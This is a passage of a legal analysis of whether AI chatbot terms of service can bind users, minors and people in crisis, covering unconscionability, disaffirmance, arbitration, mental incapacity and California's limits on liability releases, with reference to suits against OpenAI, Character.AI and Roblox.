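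To escape a term on these grounds, a user must show both that the term is oppressive and that there was procedural unfairness, meaning unfairness in how the contract was made. The California Supreme Court held in *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000) that the more oppressive a term is, the less procedural unfairness a court requires before refusing to enforce it, and vice versa. The employees in that case had to accept arbitration to get their jobs. They had to arbitrate claims of wrongful dismissal and could recover only limited lost wages, while the employer could take its own claims to court. The court refused to enforce any of the arbitration agreement, but judges can also strike out a single clause and leave the rest of a contract in force.

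Chatbot terms usually involve a modest amount of procedural unfairness because users must take them or leave them. A user who can show no other procedural unfairness would need to show that the term itself is markedly unfair. Anthropic's choice of the San Francisco courts would probably survive a challenge from a Californian. Its indemnity is more vulnerable because, read literally, it applies even to blameless consumers. OpenAI's 30-day opt-out makes its arbitration clause less oppressive, but only for people who find out about it in time. Public policy separately limits a $100 cap on a claim for a death.

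Courts judge whether a term is unconscionable as of the date of the contract. A user therefore has to argue that the clause was unfair in the circumstances the parties could foresee when the user signed up, because a bad outcome later doesn't make the clause unconscionable.

### How many people read the terms

The notice rules protect a user's chance to read the terms, but hardly anyone reads them. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen used web browsing records to follow 48,154 monthly visitors to the sites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement and, judging by how long they stayed on it, most of those read no more than a small part. The records came from ordinary shopping, so the result does not depend on what people say about their habits.

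Marotta-Wurgler had already used similar data in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (2011) to test whether more people read licences that are displayed more prominently. Companies with more prominent licences did not get significantly more readers, and the few shoppers who did read a licence were no less likely to buy when its terms were one-sided. A ticked box may therefore make a contract much easier to enforce in court without making the user any better informed.

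For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, a paper first circulated in 2016, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Students could skip the privacy policy with a "quick join" option, and 74 per cent did. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which would take about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would take about 16 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The researchers had planted clauses that allowed NameDrop to share data with the National Security Agency and employers, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Ninety-three per cent accepted the terms, and 98 per cent missed the planted clauses.

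The percentages may be somewhat different for chatbots. Students in a university study may be unusually trusting, and the software shoppers were browsing long before ChatGPT existed. Still, people who ignored the licence for software they were about to pay for are unlikely to read the terms of a free chatbot.

### What unread agreement can justify

In *Boilerplate* (2013), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argued that courts still speak of consent but now require very little of it. They began with real agreement, then accepted a click, then a notice, and finally just the opportunity to find a notice. She also objected on political grounds that when a company uses a standard form to remove rights that legislatures and courts give everyone, such as the right to sue over a careless injury, from millions of customers, it in effect replaces public law with its own.

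Defenders of standard terms mostly accept that nobody reads them. Karl Llewellyn, who played a leading role in writing American commercial law, suggested in 1960 that a customer who signs a form agrees specifically to the few points the parties discussed and gives "blanket assent" to the rest, as long as it is not unreasonable or indecent. On this view, the customer leaves the details to the company, and courts police abuses. This saves money because negotiating separately with every user would cost far more than most subscriptions are worth. In a reply to Radin, Omri Ben-Shahar (2014) compared terms to other product features. People buy refrigerators without studying the compressor. If the law forced companies to offer better terms, customers would pay for them through higher prices.

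Competition might also restrain companies. If enough customers compare terms and leave over bad ones, a company that can't tell them apart from the others has to improve its terms for everyone. But one or two readers in every 1,000 are very few to have that effect. Journalists and sites that archive terms could partly make up for this by publicising bad clauses. Lucian Bebchuk and Richard Posner (2006) proposed that reputation also restrains companies, which write harsh terms to protect themselves against dishonest customers but waive them for honest ones. That may describe refunds well, but it is less reassuring when someone has died and the company faces a large claim. OpenAI cited its limitation-of-liability clause against the Raines despite the publicity.

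The American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and lawyers whose summaries of the law often influence courts, approved a *Restatement of Consumer Contracts* in 2022 that largely follows Llewellyn's approach. The Restatement makes standard terms part of the contract if the consumer had reasonable notice of them and a reasonable opportunity to review them, and then agreed to the transaction. In return, it encourages courts to strike down unfair terms, including those that unreasonably limit a business's liability for death or personal injury. Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler were two of its three principal drafters. Her findings help explain the design, because if more disclosure will not lead more consumers to read the terms, courts may protect them better by examining the terms.

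Consumer advocates and a group of state attorneys general opposed the drafts. They feared that consumers would lose a defence that works early in a case and get in return a doctrine they must prove clause by clause, often after a company has sent them to arbitration. Adam Levitin and colleagues (2019) also reread the decisions the drafters had relied on and disputed the drafters' reading of many of them. The Ninth Circuit's recent decisions are stricter about assent than the Restatement, and Judge Nelson's concurrence in *Godun* shows that judges on that court disagree about the issue too.

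The case for unread terms is much stronger for some clauses than for others. People normally know the price before they buy, so their agreement to it is real. They rarely know which court will hear a dispute, but they don't have to do anything under that clause until a dispute arises, and it has the same effect whether or not they have read it. Llewellyn's blanket assent covers such a clause reasonably well. *Berman*, *Chabolla*, *Godun* and the two Grok cases all concerned clauses of this kind, which settle where and how a claim will be heard.

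A safety duty is different because it depends on what the user does. If a user has never seen OpenAI's requirement to check output for accuracy, the company may have a valid contract, but nobody has taken on the work of checking. An agreement the user hasn't read can determine who bears the loss after an accident, but it can't make the user take the care that would have prevented it. Saving negotiation costs doesn't solve that problem.

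People know some safety rules without reading them. Anyone who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud knows that this is wrong, and it would be odd to excuse them because they skipped the usage policy. The objection applies to duties that a reasonable adult would not guess, such as not bypassing a safeguard they have no way of knowing about. If a company wants users to carry out such duties, it has to tell them about the duties when they matter.

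## Whether terms bind minors and people in crisis

A 16-year-old who ticks a box beside clear wording has made a contract, but he can cancel it, which an adult usually cannot do. This is a problem for OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine, who was 16, accepted the risk of using ChatGPT, and a better sign-up screen would not solve it.

### Valid until the minor cancels

Under section 6700 of California's Family Code, a minor can make most contracts in the same way as an adult, and these contracts are valid from the start. Section 6710 lets the minor, but not the other party, cancel them before turning 18 "or within a reasonable time afterwards", which lawyers call *disaffirmance*. Until the minor cancels, the company can rely on the contract. Faegre Drinker's *Does California's Right for Minors to Disaffirm “Contracts” Apply to Online Purchases?* (2024) traces the doctrine in California to a decision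 of 1864 and notes that minors throughout the country have some version of it.

In *J.R. v. Electronic Arts Inc* (2024), the California Court of Appeal confirmed that a minor can cancel a contract through any act or statement that clearly shows an intention to reject it. The court also repeated an older explanation that the rule protects minors from "their own improvidence" and discourages adults from contracting with them. A company that accepts teenage customers therefore risks being unable to enforce its terms against them.

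If a minor dies, section 6710 also lets the minor's heirs or personal representative cancel the contract. If California law governs whatever terms Adam Raine accepted, his parents, who sued only four months after his death, can probably cancel them. Cancelling would remove the contractual basis for applying OpenAI's liability clause to the survival action, which continues Adam's own claim.

A minor who lied about their age has a less certain right to cancel. Under the traditional American rule, the minor can still cancel, because otherwise a company could prevent cancellation by putting a statement of age on every form. Some states have changed this by statute. In Washington, for example, a minor cannot cancel if their own false statement gave the other party good reason to believe they were an adult. Section 6710 contains no such exception, though a company could still argue that it would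 be unfair to let the minor benefit from the lie. That argument would be weaker if the company's chatbot had helped the user with schoolwork for months.

Continued use has caused minors more trouble in the recent cases. In *Garcia v. Roblox*, which is unrelated to Megan Garcia's case, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2026) considered a girl who had used Roblox since she was nine or ten. Her family sued over the collection of her data, and the judge accepted that by suing she had shown that she intended to cancel the contract. But she kept using her account until 8 September 2025. The judge held that she could not accept the contract's benefits while rejecting its obligations, and sent her claims up to that date to arbitration.

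The boy in *J.R.* also kept playing after he sued, but only for about two weeks. Six months later he signed a declaration that he had stopped playing and was cancelling his agreements. Because of the cancellation, the court did not send his claims about earlier play to arbitration. Families therefore have reason to stop using the service before cancelling.

A teenager who can't stop talking to a companion character could lose the right to cancel the terms by continuing to use it, even when the lawsuit alleges that the chatbot caused this dependence. A judge might distinguish compulsive use from a free choice to keep playing a game, but the ruling in *Garcia* doesn't make that distinction.

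### When an arbitrator decides whether the child can cancel

Most of these rulings come from companies' attempts to move children's lawsuits into arbitration. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements on the same footing as other contracts, and the US Supreme Court treats an arbitration clause as separate from the contract that contains it. Many companies add a *delegation clause*, which lets the arbitrator decide whether the arbitration agreement itself is valid. In *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010), the Supreme Court treated this clause as a separate agreement too. A judge must enforce it unless the claimant objects to the delegation clause specifically. If the claimant objects only to the contract as a whole, the arbitrator decides.

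A child who says "I have cancelled the contract" appears to be objecting to the whole contract. An arbitrator whose authority comes from that contract may therefore decide whether the child is still bound by it.

*J.R.* shows how a child can avoid this. The boy had accepted Electronic Arts' user agreement to play *Apex Legends*, a free game, and later sued over how the company sold in-game currency to minors. His declaration cancelled "any" contract or agreement he had accepted through his account. Electronic Arts argued that this did not single out the delegation clause. The appeal court answered that "any" covered the user agreement, the arbitration agreement and the delegation clause, because he had accepted all three through the same account. The trial judge had said it made "no sense" that adding four words to the declaration, "and the delegation provision", would change who decides.

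Federal judges have been less receptive to this argument. Courthouse News' *Minor 'Fortnite' players can't dodge arbitration over privacy claims* (2025) describes a ruling on six children who accepted *Fortnite*'s terms when they were under 13 and said they had disaffirmed, or cancelled, those terms by suing. Judge Robert Huie sent that question to the arbitrator. He did not consider the state court decision in *J.R.* binding on a question of federal arbitration law, and he noted that two federal appeals courts had also left disaffirmance to arbitrators.

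In *Williams v. Moon Active*, decided on 9 December 2025, a girl had played *Coin Master*, a mobile game with a slot machine feature, after a pop-up asked her to confirm that she was over 18 and accepted the terms. Her lawyers wrote to the company cancelling "all contracts". Maatman, Anderson and Bork report in *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* that the judge treated this as an objection to the terms as a whole, which the arbitrator had to decide. The judge distinguished *J.R.* because the boy in that case had cancelled "any" contract, not "all contracts".

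The distinction is hard to defend. Cancelling "all contracts" with a company has the same effect as cancelling "any contract" with it, and *J.R.* had expressly rejected the idea that a minor must use particular words. But a family's lawyer can't safely ignore *Williams*, and would be sensible to name and cancel the terms, the arbitration agreement and the delegation clause separately in the letter.

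A child who has to go to arbitration may still win, because the arbitrator should apply section 6710 too. But arbitration is private, its decisions do not bind later cases, and the losing side has very limited grounds for appeal. Arbitration also means fewer public rulings on whether a chatbot's terms bind a child.

The choice between state and federal court also matters. The coordinated ChatGPT cases are before a California state judge, who must follow published decisions of the state's appeal courts, such as *J.R.* A family that sued over the same conversations in federal court might get the opposite ruling.

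### Character.AI and the $100 cap

Two families filed an injury lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas in December 2024, one on behalf of a 17-year-old boy and the other on behalf of an 11-year-old. According to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025), Google and Character.AI's founders asked the court in March 2025 to send the case to arbitration under Character.AI's terms.

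MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025) reports that the parents said the arbitration clause was "buried" in the terms and could not bind children. But they also said the defendants' "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy left them no practical choice but to let an arbitrator decide whether the clause was enforceable.

The boy's mother, A.F. (2025), told the Senate in *Testimony of A.F* that the company had made clear a family would be "stuck in appeals for years" if it refused to arbitrate. The threat was realistic because a company can appeal at once if a judge refuses to order arbitration, and since a 2023 Supreme Court decision the federal trial court must pause the case until the appeal is over. She also said that Character.AI refused to take part once the family had started an arbitration to void the contract, and that it made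 her son give evidence while he was in a mental health institution, against his treatment team's advice.

In October 2025, a magistrate judge lifted the pause on one child's claims in court after an arbitrator found that the arbitration clause did not cover them, according to *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). As reported, this finding concerns which disputes the clause covered, so it does not establish that a minor can cancel Character.AI's terms or that a $100 cap is invalid.

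The cap would be difficult to enforce against a boy who accepted the contract at 15, because he can disaffirm it. On 30 September 2025, a judge in the same federal district refused to send an injury claim involving a camera drone to arbitration. Only the family's minor son had downloaded the drone's app and accepted its terms, and Haynes Boone's *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2025) reports that the court found he had validly disaffirmed them. The contract's practical value to Character.AI was the delay. Seven months passed between the motion to compel arbitration and the first child's return to court, and A.F. said the prospect of years of appeals had pushed her family into arbitration.

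### When the parent accepted the terms

Companies can avoid disaffirmance if a parent has accepted the terms, because the parent, as an adult, cannot disaffirm them. California law allows a judge to hold someone to an arbitration agreement they did not sign if their relationship with a signer makes that fair, and the relationship between parent and child can be enough.

National Law Review's *CLICK, AGREE, AND YOUR KIDS ARE BOUND* (2026) reports that the court in *A.A. v. Roku*, decided on 14 May 2026, ordered six children under 13 to arbitrate their privacy claims. The children had watched programmes on streaming devices that their parents had bought and set up. They had not accepted any terms themselves, but their parents had ticked a box and had not used the 30-day opt-out. The court declined to follow a 2021 decision that had limited this approach to settings such as medical care and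 school activities. It reasoned that people could otherwise avoid terms by getting someone else to open an account. That explains why an adult should be bound, but it is less convincing for a young child who had no say in how the account was opened.

The judge in *Garcia* used the same approach as a further reason to send the Roblox player to arbitration, because her parents had downloaded the app and supervised her use. He also relied on Roblox's 2025 terms, which left to the arbitrator any claim that the terms were "void or voidable", and a minor's contract is voidable. But he had ruled on the girl's disaffirmance himself before he reached that clause, so judges have not settled even which of these questions to decide first.

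In *Murphy v. Roblox Corporation* (2025), Roblox could not prove that a parent had agreed to its terms. Damien Uhl had allowed his 12-year-old daughter to play, and someone had opened her account with his permission and his email address. The account had made more than 160 purchases of the platform's currency. Roblox argued that Uhl accepted its terms by buying the currency or by letting his daughter buy it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California ruled on 9 July 2025 that the company had not proved either. The court also held that Roblox had given up its right to arbitrate by first asking for the case to be dismissed on its merits. The Ninth Circuit upheld that second ground in September 2026, over a dissent, according to Sandy (2026) in *“Play Now, Arbitrate Later”—“Not So Fast,” Ninth Circuit Says*.

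Both rulings in Uhl's case matter for chatbots, although neither depended on a minor's power to cancel a contract. OpenAI requires a teenager to have a parent's permission but does not ask the parent to accept anything. Uhl's permission was not enough to make him a party to Roblox's terms, so a parent who merely knows that a teenager uses ChatGPT has a good argument that they are not a party to OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's parental controls could change that, because a parent who links their own account to a teenager's has accepted the terms and knows who is using the service. Those were the facts that mattered in *A.A. v. Roku*.

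The claims in *A.A. v. Roku* and *Garcia* concerned privacy, and Uhl's concerned misrepresentation and false advertising. None of these families sued over a physical or psychological injury, and the orders decided only where the claims would be heard. The orders are therefore weak authority for limiting a child's compensation for an injury because a parent clicked to accept the terms.

### Whether a parent can sign away an injury claim

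A parent may sign an arbitration clause that would move a child's injury claim out of court and into arbitration, or a release that would end the claim. States disagree about whether either one binds the child.

California is unusually favourable to businesses because its courts have let a parent's release bind a child. In *Hohe v. San Diego Unified School District* (1990), a student was injured during a hypnotism show at her school after her father had signed releases. The court held that she could not disaffirm them, because that power protects minors from their own bad decisions and this decision was an adult's. Later decisions have followed *Hohe* in cases about recreation, although the California Supreme Court has noted that most states appear to disagree.

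California courts have long let parents agree to arbitration on their children's behalf. In 1965 the state's Supreme Court held a child to an arbitration clause in her father's contract for medical care because the clause "does no more than specify a forum for the settlement of disputes".

The California Court of Appeal combined the two lines of cases in *Beverly v. Sabo Eventing* (2026). A girl was hurt dismounting from a horse, and she alleged that the stable had replaced part of the stirrup with a hair tie. Her mother had signed a document containing a release and an arbitration clause. The trial judge let the girl disaffirm the arbitration clause, but the appeal court reversed. It reasoned that if a child can't cancel a release her parent signed, she can't cancel a clause that merely changes where her claim is heard. The decision is unpublished, so lawyers generally cannot cite it as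 precedent in other California cases.

*Beverly* distinguished a 2007 case about a child actor whose mother had signed his contract with a talent manager. An arbitrator had awarded the manager more than $150,000 in commissions and interest and over $400,000 in projected future earnings. The court let the boy cancel the contract because it imposed "significant affirmative responsibilities" on him. A chatbot company that obtained a parent's signature might face a similar argument. Its terms would resemble the father's releases in *Hohe* if they only released the company, but would look more like the actor's contract if they also required the child to check every answer and cover the company's legal costs.

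In *Hojnowski v. Vans Skate Park* (2006), a 12-year-old broke his leg at a skate park after his mother had signed a form containing a liability release and an arbitration clause. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce the release, reasoning that children cannot judge the hazards of a commercial facility, while the operator can inspect it, train its staff and insure against accidents. The court enforced the arbitration clause because the boy could still pursue his claim in arbitration.

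The Pennsylvania Supreme Court also held, in *Santiago v. Philly Trampoline Park, LLC* (Donohue, 2025), that one parent's signature on a trampoline park's agreement did not bind the child or the other parent to arbitration. The two cases involved children aged three and five who had been injured on trampolines. The intermediate court had explained that parents have authority over a child's care but not automatically over the child's property, which includes a legal claim. A partial dissent in the state Supreme Court argued that arbitration leaves a child's rights intact and that parents are better placed than judges to choose it.

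The trampoline park's agreement also made the signing parent promise to cover any claim brought on the child's behalf. Under that kind of indemnity, parents might have to reimburse the park for damages their child wins. The Pennsylvania ruling dealt only with arbitration and did not decide whether such a promise, or the release, was valid. If chatbot companies begin asking parents to sign agreements, families will need to check them for indemnities.

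For now, this conflict between states has little bearing on the main chatbot cases. *Hohe* depended on a father's signature on a release for a particular event. A teenager who signs up for ChatGPT without a parent makes his own contract, which he can cancel.

### Adults in psychosis or suicidal crisis

An adult who was seriously ill when they accepted the terms may be able to escape them on the ground of *mental incapacity*, but this is much harder to prove than a date of birth. California's Probate Code presumes that people can make contracts, and a diagnosis alone does not rebut the presumption. There must be evidence of a deficit in a mental function, such as memory or reasoning, that significantly impaired the person's ability to understand the consequences of the act in question. Under the Code, delusions and hallucinations can be evidence of such a deficit, but someone who believes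 he has made a world-changing discovery may still fully understand what it means to open an account.

The consequences depend on how severe the impairment was. Under California's Civil Code, a person "entirely without understanding" has no power to contract. Someone less severely impaired may be able to rescind a contract. Courts also expect less understanding for a simple transaction than for a complicated one. Pressing "Sign up" looks simple, but the linked terms seem more complicated, with a liability cap and an arbitration clause.

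Timing is the plaintiffs' largest obstacle in the delusion cases. Courts assess whether a person had capacity when they made the contract, and these plaintiffs allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them ill. If that is right, they were probably well when they signed up, and becoming ill later does not undo the contract. A company can weaken its position by claiming that the user accepted the terms again with every message, or accepted an update during the crisis, because the user may have lacked capacity by then.

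The chat history would be unusually good evidence of the user's state of mind on the day he accepted the terms, but it could help either side. He may have written delusional messages at midnight and a competent work email the next morning. Psychiatrists hired by each side would have to reconstruct what he could understand when he clicked "accept", perhaps years earlier.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) recognises mental illness as another form of incapacity. A person may cancel a contract if the illness left them unable to act reasonably in the transaction and the other party had reason to know of their condition. This rule drew on *Ortelere v. Teachers' Retirement Board* (1969), a New York case about a teacher on leave for mental illness who, shortly before her death, chose a larger pension that left her husband nothing. She understood the scheme well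 enough to send the board detailed questions, but the court allowed her husband to argue that illness had controlled her choice, because the board knew why she was on leave.

This approach could matter for a company that monitors conversations for signs of psychosis. If its software flags a user's delusions and the company then asks him to accept new terms, it arguably has reason to know of his condition. It has no such information when a stranger opens an account. The argument is also weaker in California, where the usual test focuses on whether the person understood what they were doing.

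A person in a suicidal crisis will usually fail both tests. Despair does not normally stop someone from understanding a contract, and a company that knows nothing about a new user has no reason to suspect a crisis. The doctrine of undue influence protects some people who understood what they signed. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California court let a teacher pursue a claim that school officials had pressured him into resigning when he had not slept for 40 hours. But those officials had gone to his apartment and urged him to sign at once, and a user on a sign-up page does not face that kind of pressure.

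The result is a sharp divide at age 18. A healthy 17-year-old can cancel a chatbot's terms for any reason, but a 19-year-old who accepted them during a crisis generally can't, unless she can show that she didn't understand what she was doing. She can still argue that a particular clause is unconscionable, and public policy limits some releases of liability.

A minor has a stronger right to escape a contract than an adult who claims mental incapacity, but may have more difficulty getting a judge to rule on it. In *Buckeye Check Cashing v. Cardegna* (2006), the Supreme Court distinguished disputes about whether a contract is valid from disputes about whether one was ever formed, and mentioned a signer's lack of mental capacity among the latter. A judge may therefore decide the adult's incapacity claim despite a delegation clause, though lower courts have disagreed about this. A minor's contract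 exists until the minor cancels it, so some federal judges have left disaffirmance to the arbitrator.

### What remains after the contract is cancelled

If the Raines cancel all the terms Adam accepted, OpenAI can no longer use the contract to limit the damages on his claim or to send it to arbitration, and it cannot sue his estate for breach of contract. But it can still tell a jury that he misused ChatGPT.

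Disaffirmance cancels a minor's obligations under a contract but doesn't change the facts. A company can therefore still benefit from showing that a 16-year-old broke a rule, even though the law protects him from his own poor judgement in accepting it. Similarly, if a 12-year-old dives into a swimming pool despite a "No diving" sign, the owner can point to the sign and the dive even though the child could not have signed a contract promising to obey it. The jury then considers whether the child saw the sign and understood the danger, and what else the owner should have done, using a standard of care that takes the child's age into account.

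Cancelling the contract does make OpenAI's argument harder. Under a contract, OpenAI could rely on a term that Adam never read, but once the contract is cancelled, the term is useful mainly as a warning, and a warning he never saw cannot have influenced him. OpenAI's best evidence would be what appeared in the conversation, such as a refusal that he deliberately evaded, and the usage policy behind a link would add little to it.

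OpenAI can also require parental permission without a contract, just as a cinema can refuse to admit children to a film. It would still have to show a link between the missing permission and Adam's death.

A family can also cite a company's terms against it after the child has cancelled them. The Texas complaint against Character.AI alleges that the company's chatbots repeatedly violated its terms of service in tests. The families did not need a contract to allege this, because they were using the terms to show what the company thought its product should not do.

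## Clauses that waive or cap liability for injury

An adult who was well when she signed up and ticked a box beside clear wording has agreed to a chatbot's terms. If she is later injured, the company can cite the clauses that put the risk on her and cap her damages. American courts enforce many such clauses, including some that end claims over permanent disability, but refuse others on grounds of public policy, even when nobody disputes the agreement. The rules vary by state. Virginia's courts do not enforce advance releases of liability for personal injury, and Louisiana's Civil Code makes them null. California, whose law OpenAI and Anthropic both choose in their terms, allows some of these releases but not others.

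### Section 1668 and the hospital's release

Under section 1668 of California's Civil Code, which dates from 1872, a contract is against public policy if its object, "directly or indirectly", is to exempt someone from responsibility for fraud, for wilful injury to another person or their property, or for "violation of law, whether willful or negligent". For decades courts disagreed about whether the last phrase covers ordinary negligence. Some struck down every release for negligence, while others applied the section only to gross negligence or to breaches of a statute.

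The California Supreme Court's *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963) replaced this confusion with a test based on the kind of service involved. Hugo Tunkl entered the University of California's hospital in Los Angeles in June 1956 and signed its conditions of admission. One condition released the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence, as long as it had chosen them with due care. Tunkl sued over his treatment by two doctors, and his widow continued the case after he died. He had been in great pain, under sedation and probably unable to read when he signed, but a jury found that he knew or should have known what the release meant. The court therefore accepted that he had agreed to the release and considered only whether the law would enforce it.

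All seven judges refused to enforce it. A release for negligence is invalid, they held, if the transaction affects the public interest, which they judged by six characteristics:

1. The business is of a type that people generally think suitable for public regulation.
2. It performs a service of great importance to the public, often a practical necessity for some people.
3. It offers the service to anyone who wants it, or to anyone who meets set standards.
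4. Because the service is essential, the business has a decisive bargaining advantage over its customers.
5. It uses a standard adhesion contract and does not let customers pay a reasonable extra fee for protection against negligence.
6. The transaction puts the customer, or the customer's property, under the business's control and exposes them to its carelessness.

The hospital had all six, but a transaction needs only some of them. The court reasoned that a patient in this position "does not really acquiesce voluntarily in the contractual shifting of the risk". The *Tunkl* test differs from unconscionability, which mostly concerns how the parties made their contract and how lopsided it is, because courts applying *Tunkl* also consider what would happen to the public if everyone who provided such a service could contract out of taking care.

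Later courts used the test against residential landlords, child care providers, banks, escrow companies, car repairers and a harbour that rented boat berths. A service therefore does not have to save lives to qualify.

### The six factors and chatbots

No court appears to have applied *Tunkl* to a chatbot's terms. The arguments differ between general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and companion chatbots, such as Character.AI, which people use mainly for the company of a character.

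On *regulation*, the user of a companion chatbot has the simpler case, because California has a statute specifically about such products. The user of a general-purpose chatbot can cite a growing number of AI laws. A company could answer that almost every business faces some regulation. California regulates gym membership contracts in detail, for example, yet its courts still enforce gyms' liability releases.

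*Importance to the public* is the hardest factor to predict. People use general-purpose chatbots for schoolwork, their jobs and medical questions, and someone with a disability may depend on one to read or write. The company's best reply is that users can turn to search engines, libraries and rival chatbots, and that going without a chatbot is not like being turned away from a hospital. A companion chatbot looks more like entertainment. Its users can argue that isolated people treat it as a substitute for counselling, and that *Tunkl* only requires necessity for "some members of the public". But the company can say that those people need a counsellor, and that becoming attached to the chatbot later does not make it essential at sign-up.

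Neither kind of company has a strong argument on *openness to the public*. Either could say that it excludes children or reserves the right to close accounts, but the court held that it made no difference that the hospital selected its patients.

On *bargaining advantage*, the court observed that "the admission room of a hospital contains no bargaining table". Users can't negotiate on a sign-up page either. A company can argue that its customers, unlike a patient, have time to compare rivals and nothing to lose by leaving. But OpenAI, Anthropic and, by A.F.'s account, Character.AI all chose the same $100 cap, which weakens that argument. The user of a companion chatbot may add that she can't take a character's memory of her to a competitor, although this was not yet a problem when she joined.

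The factor about *paying for protection* favours users of both products. Paying $20 a month for ChatGPT raises the cap from $100 to $240, which is of no practical use after a serious injury. The company's best defence is that it gives the service away to a very large number of people, and if it had to insure each of them against injury, it might have to charge them all or withdraw the free version.

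*Control* is the factor that most favours the company. Unlike a patient under anaesthetic, a chatbot user decides what to do with each answer and can close the window. The user can reply that the company decides what the model says, what it remembers and when its safeguards operate, and can change all of this overnight. A court may find that this is control of the service, not of the customer. The user's argument is stronger when a general-purpose chatbot operates her email or bank account, because it then controls her property. With a companion chatbot, a user can argue that a product designed to create attachment gains power over a lonely or ill person. But that power is influence rather than control, and a judge who accepted the argument would come close to deciding that the design caused the harm.

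Both kinds of chatbot therefore meet at least two of the factors, openness and the lack of any option to buy protection, and arguably the one about bargaining. A gym meets these factors too, so the outcome would probably depend on whether the service is a necessity. General-purpose companies promote their chatbots for study, work and health, which could weaken their case. A companion app's release is more likely to be upheld because the company can describe the app as a pastime.

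### Gyms, ski slopes and scuba lessons

Companies can cite many recreation cases in support of these clauses. California's appeal courts have upheld releases for ordinary negligence in gyms, ski resorts, motor and bicycle races, skydiving, horse riding, white-water rafting and scuba diving. They usually reason that nobody needs these services, so the release is a private matter. Courts in most other states agree, but the supreme courts of Vermont and Connecticut have refused to enforce ski-slope releases against people injured by the resort's own carelessness.

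Gina Stelluti's case shows how far the majority approach goes. She joined a gym, signed its release and went straight to a spinning class, where she told the instructor she was a beginner. Soon after the class began, the handlebars came off her bicycle. Experts concluded that the instructor had forgotten to make sure they were secure. The New Jersey Supreme Court enforced the release anyway, over a vigorous dissent.

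*Assumption of Risk in Consumer Contracts and the Distraction of Unconscionability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, criticises this result and others like it. It argues that a release should cover only the dangers inherent in an activity. A gym can fairly hold a member to her acceptance of sore muscles from spinning, but not of loose handlebars, which are a risk of a badly run gym. The article also argues that courts have drifted into asking how fairly the customer's signature was obtained, when they should ask how enforcing the release would affect safety. This has happened outside sport too, as when an Arkansas court enforced an equipment rental company's release even though the loader it rented out had tipped over and left the customer with permanent spinal injuries.

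Under the article's distinction, a chatbot user might fairly accept the risk of a wrong date or a bad recipe. Warnings about inaccurate output describe that risk, but they do not mention that the product might agree with a delusion or help plan a suicide. It is hard to say that a user accepted a danger she had no reason to imagine.

The recreation cases also involve a release that somebody signs for one activity, usually in blunt language. California courts expect a release for negligence to be clear and explicit, and they read ambiguous wording against the business. Anthropic's terms mention negligence, but OpenAI's statement that any use of output is "at your sole risk" does not. A user could therefore argue that OpenAI's wording is not explicit enough to cover negligence, before a judge considers *Tunkl*.

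### Gross negligence

A release that survives *Tunkl* still covers only ordinary carelessness. The California Supreme Court's *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) concerned Katie Janeway, a 14-year-old with cerebral palsy and epilepsy who attended the city's summer camp for disabled children. Her mother had told the camp that Katie had seizures, often in water, and had signed a form releasing the city from liability for "any negligent act". The city assigned a counsellor to watch her. About an hour before Katie drowned, the counsellor saw her have a mild seizure and sent a colleague to tell a supervisor, who said the message never arrived. The counsellor watched Katie for 45 minutes, then let her swim. She looked away for no more than 15 seconds, and Katie went under in the crowded pool.

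The court held that a release of liability for future gross negligence in recreation is generally unenforceable. It defined gross negligence as a failure to take "even scant care", or as behaviour that falls extremely far short of what a reasonable person would do. It reasoned that nobody should be able to contract out of a minimal standard of care, however unimportant the service, so a court considers how badly the defendant behaved and does not need *Tunkl*'s six factors. The judges declined to decide whether the release barred a claim for ordinary negligence.

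The city and its supporters, including Bally Total Fitness and the motor-racing body NASCAR, had argued for the opposite rule and predicted harm to recreation programmes. The National Sea Grant Law Center's *City's Liability Waiver Invalid* notes that the court found no evidence for this. Washington, Massachusetts and Nebraska already had rules similar to the court's, and their public programmes had not suffered.

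For a chatbot company, the dispute would be about what it knew and what it did. If an adult's family could prove what the Raines allege, that OpenAI's system kept flagging mentions of suicide while the conversations went on, a jury could well find gross negligence. OpenAI would point to ChatGPT's repeated recommendations to seek help as proof of at least scant care. Similar evidence worked in *Grebing v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2015), where a California appeal court rejected a gross negligence claim over a faulty exercise machine because the gym employed somebody to inspect its equipment. But Katie Janeway's parents were able to proceed with their case even though her camp had given her a personal counsellor.

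Juries usually decide whether conduct was grossly negligent, so a release is also less useful for ending a case early. A company might eventually defeat the claim, but only after handing over its test results, internal messages and monitoring records, which may be the evidence it least wants a jury to see.

### Caps, wilful injury and broken statutes

Chatbot terms use liability caps as well as complete releases. A company could argue that a cap doesn't "exempt" it from responsibility, since it still has to pay something. California's judges rejected that argument for deliberate wrongs in a dispute between New England Country Foods, which sold a barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's, and VanLaw Food Products, which it had hired to make the sauce. New England Country Foods alleged that VanLaw secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it to Trader Joe's directly. VanLaw relied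 on contract clauses that excluded lost profits and capped other damages at two years' revenue.

The California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc* (2025) that section 1668 invalidates any limit on damages for wilful injury to a person or their property. The court said the legislature did not intend to let parties "privately negotiate how much they are willing to pay to inflict willful injury". The rule applies even between businesses that bargained as equals, and *Tunkl*'s factors are irrelevant to it.

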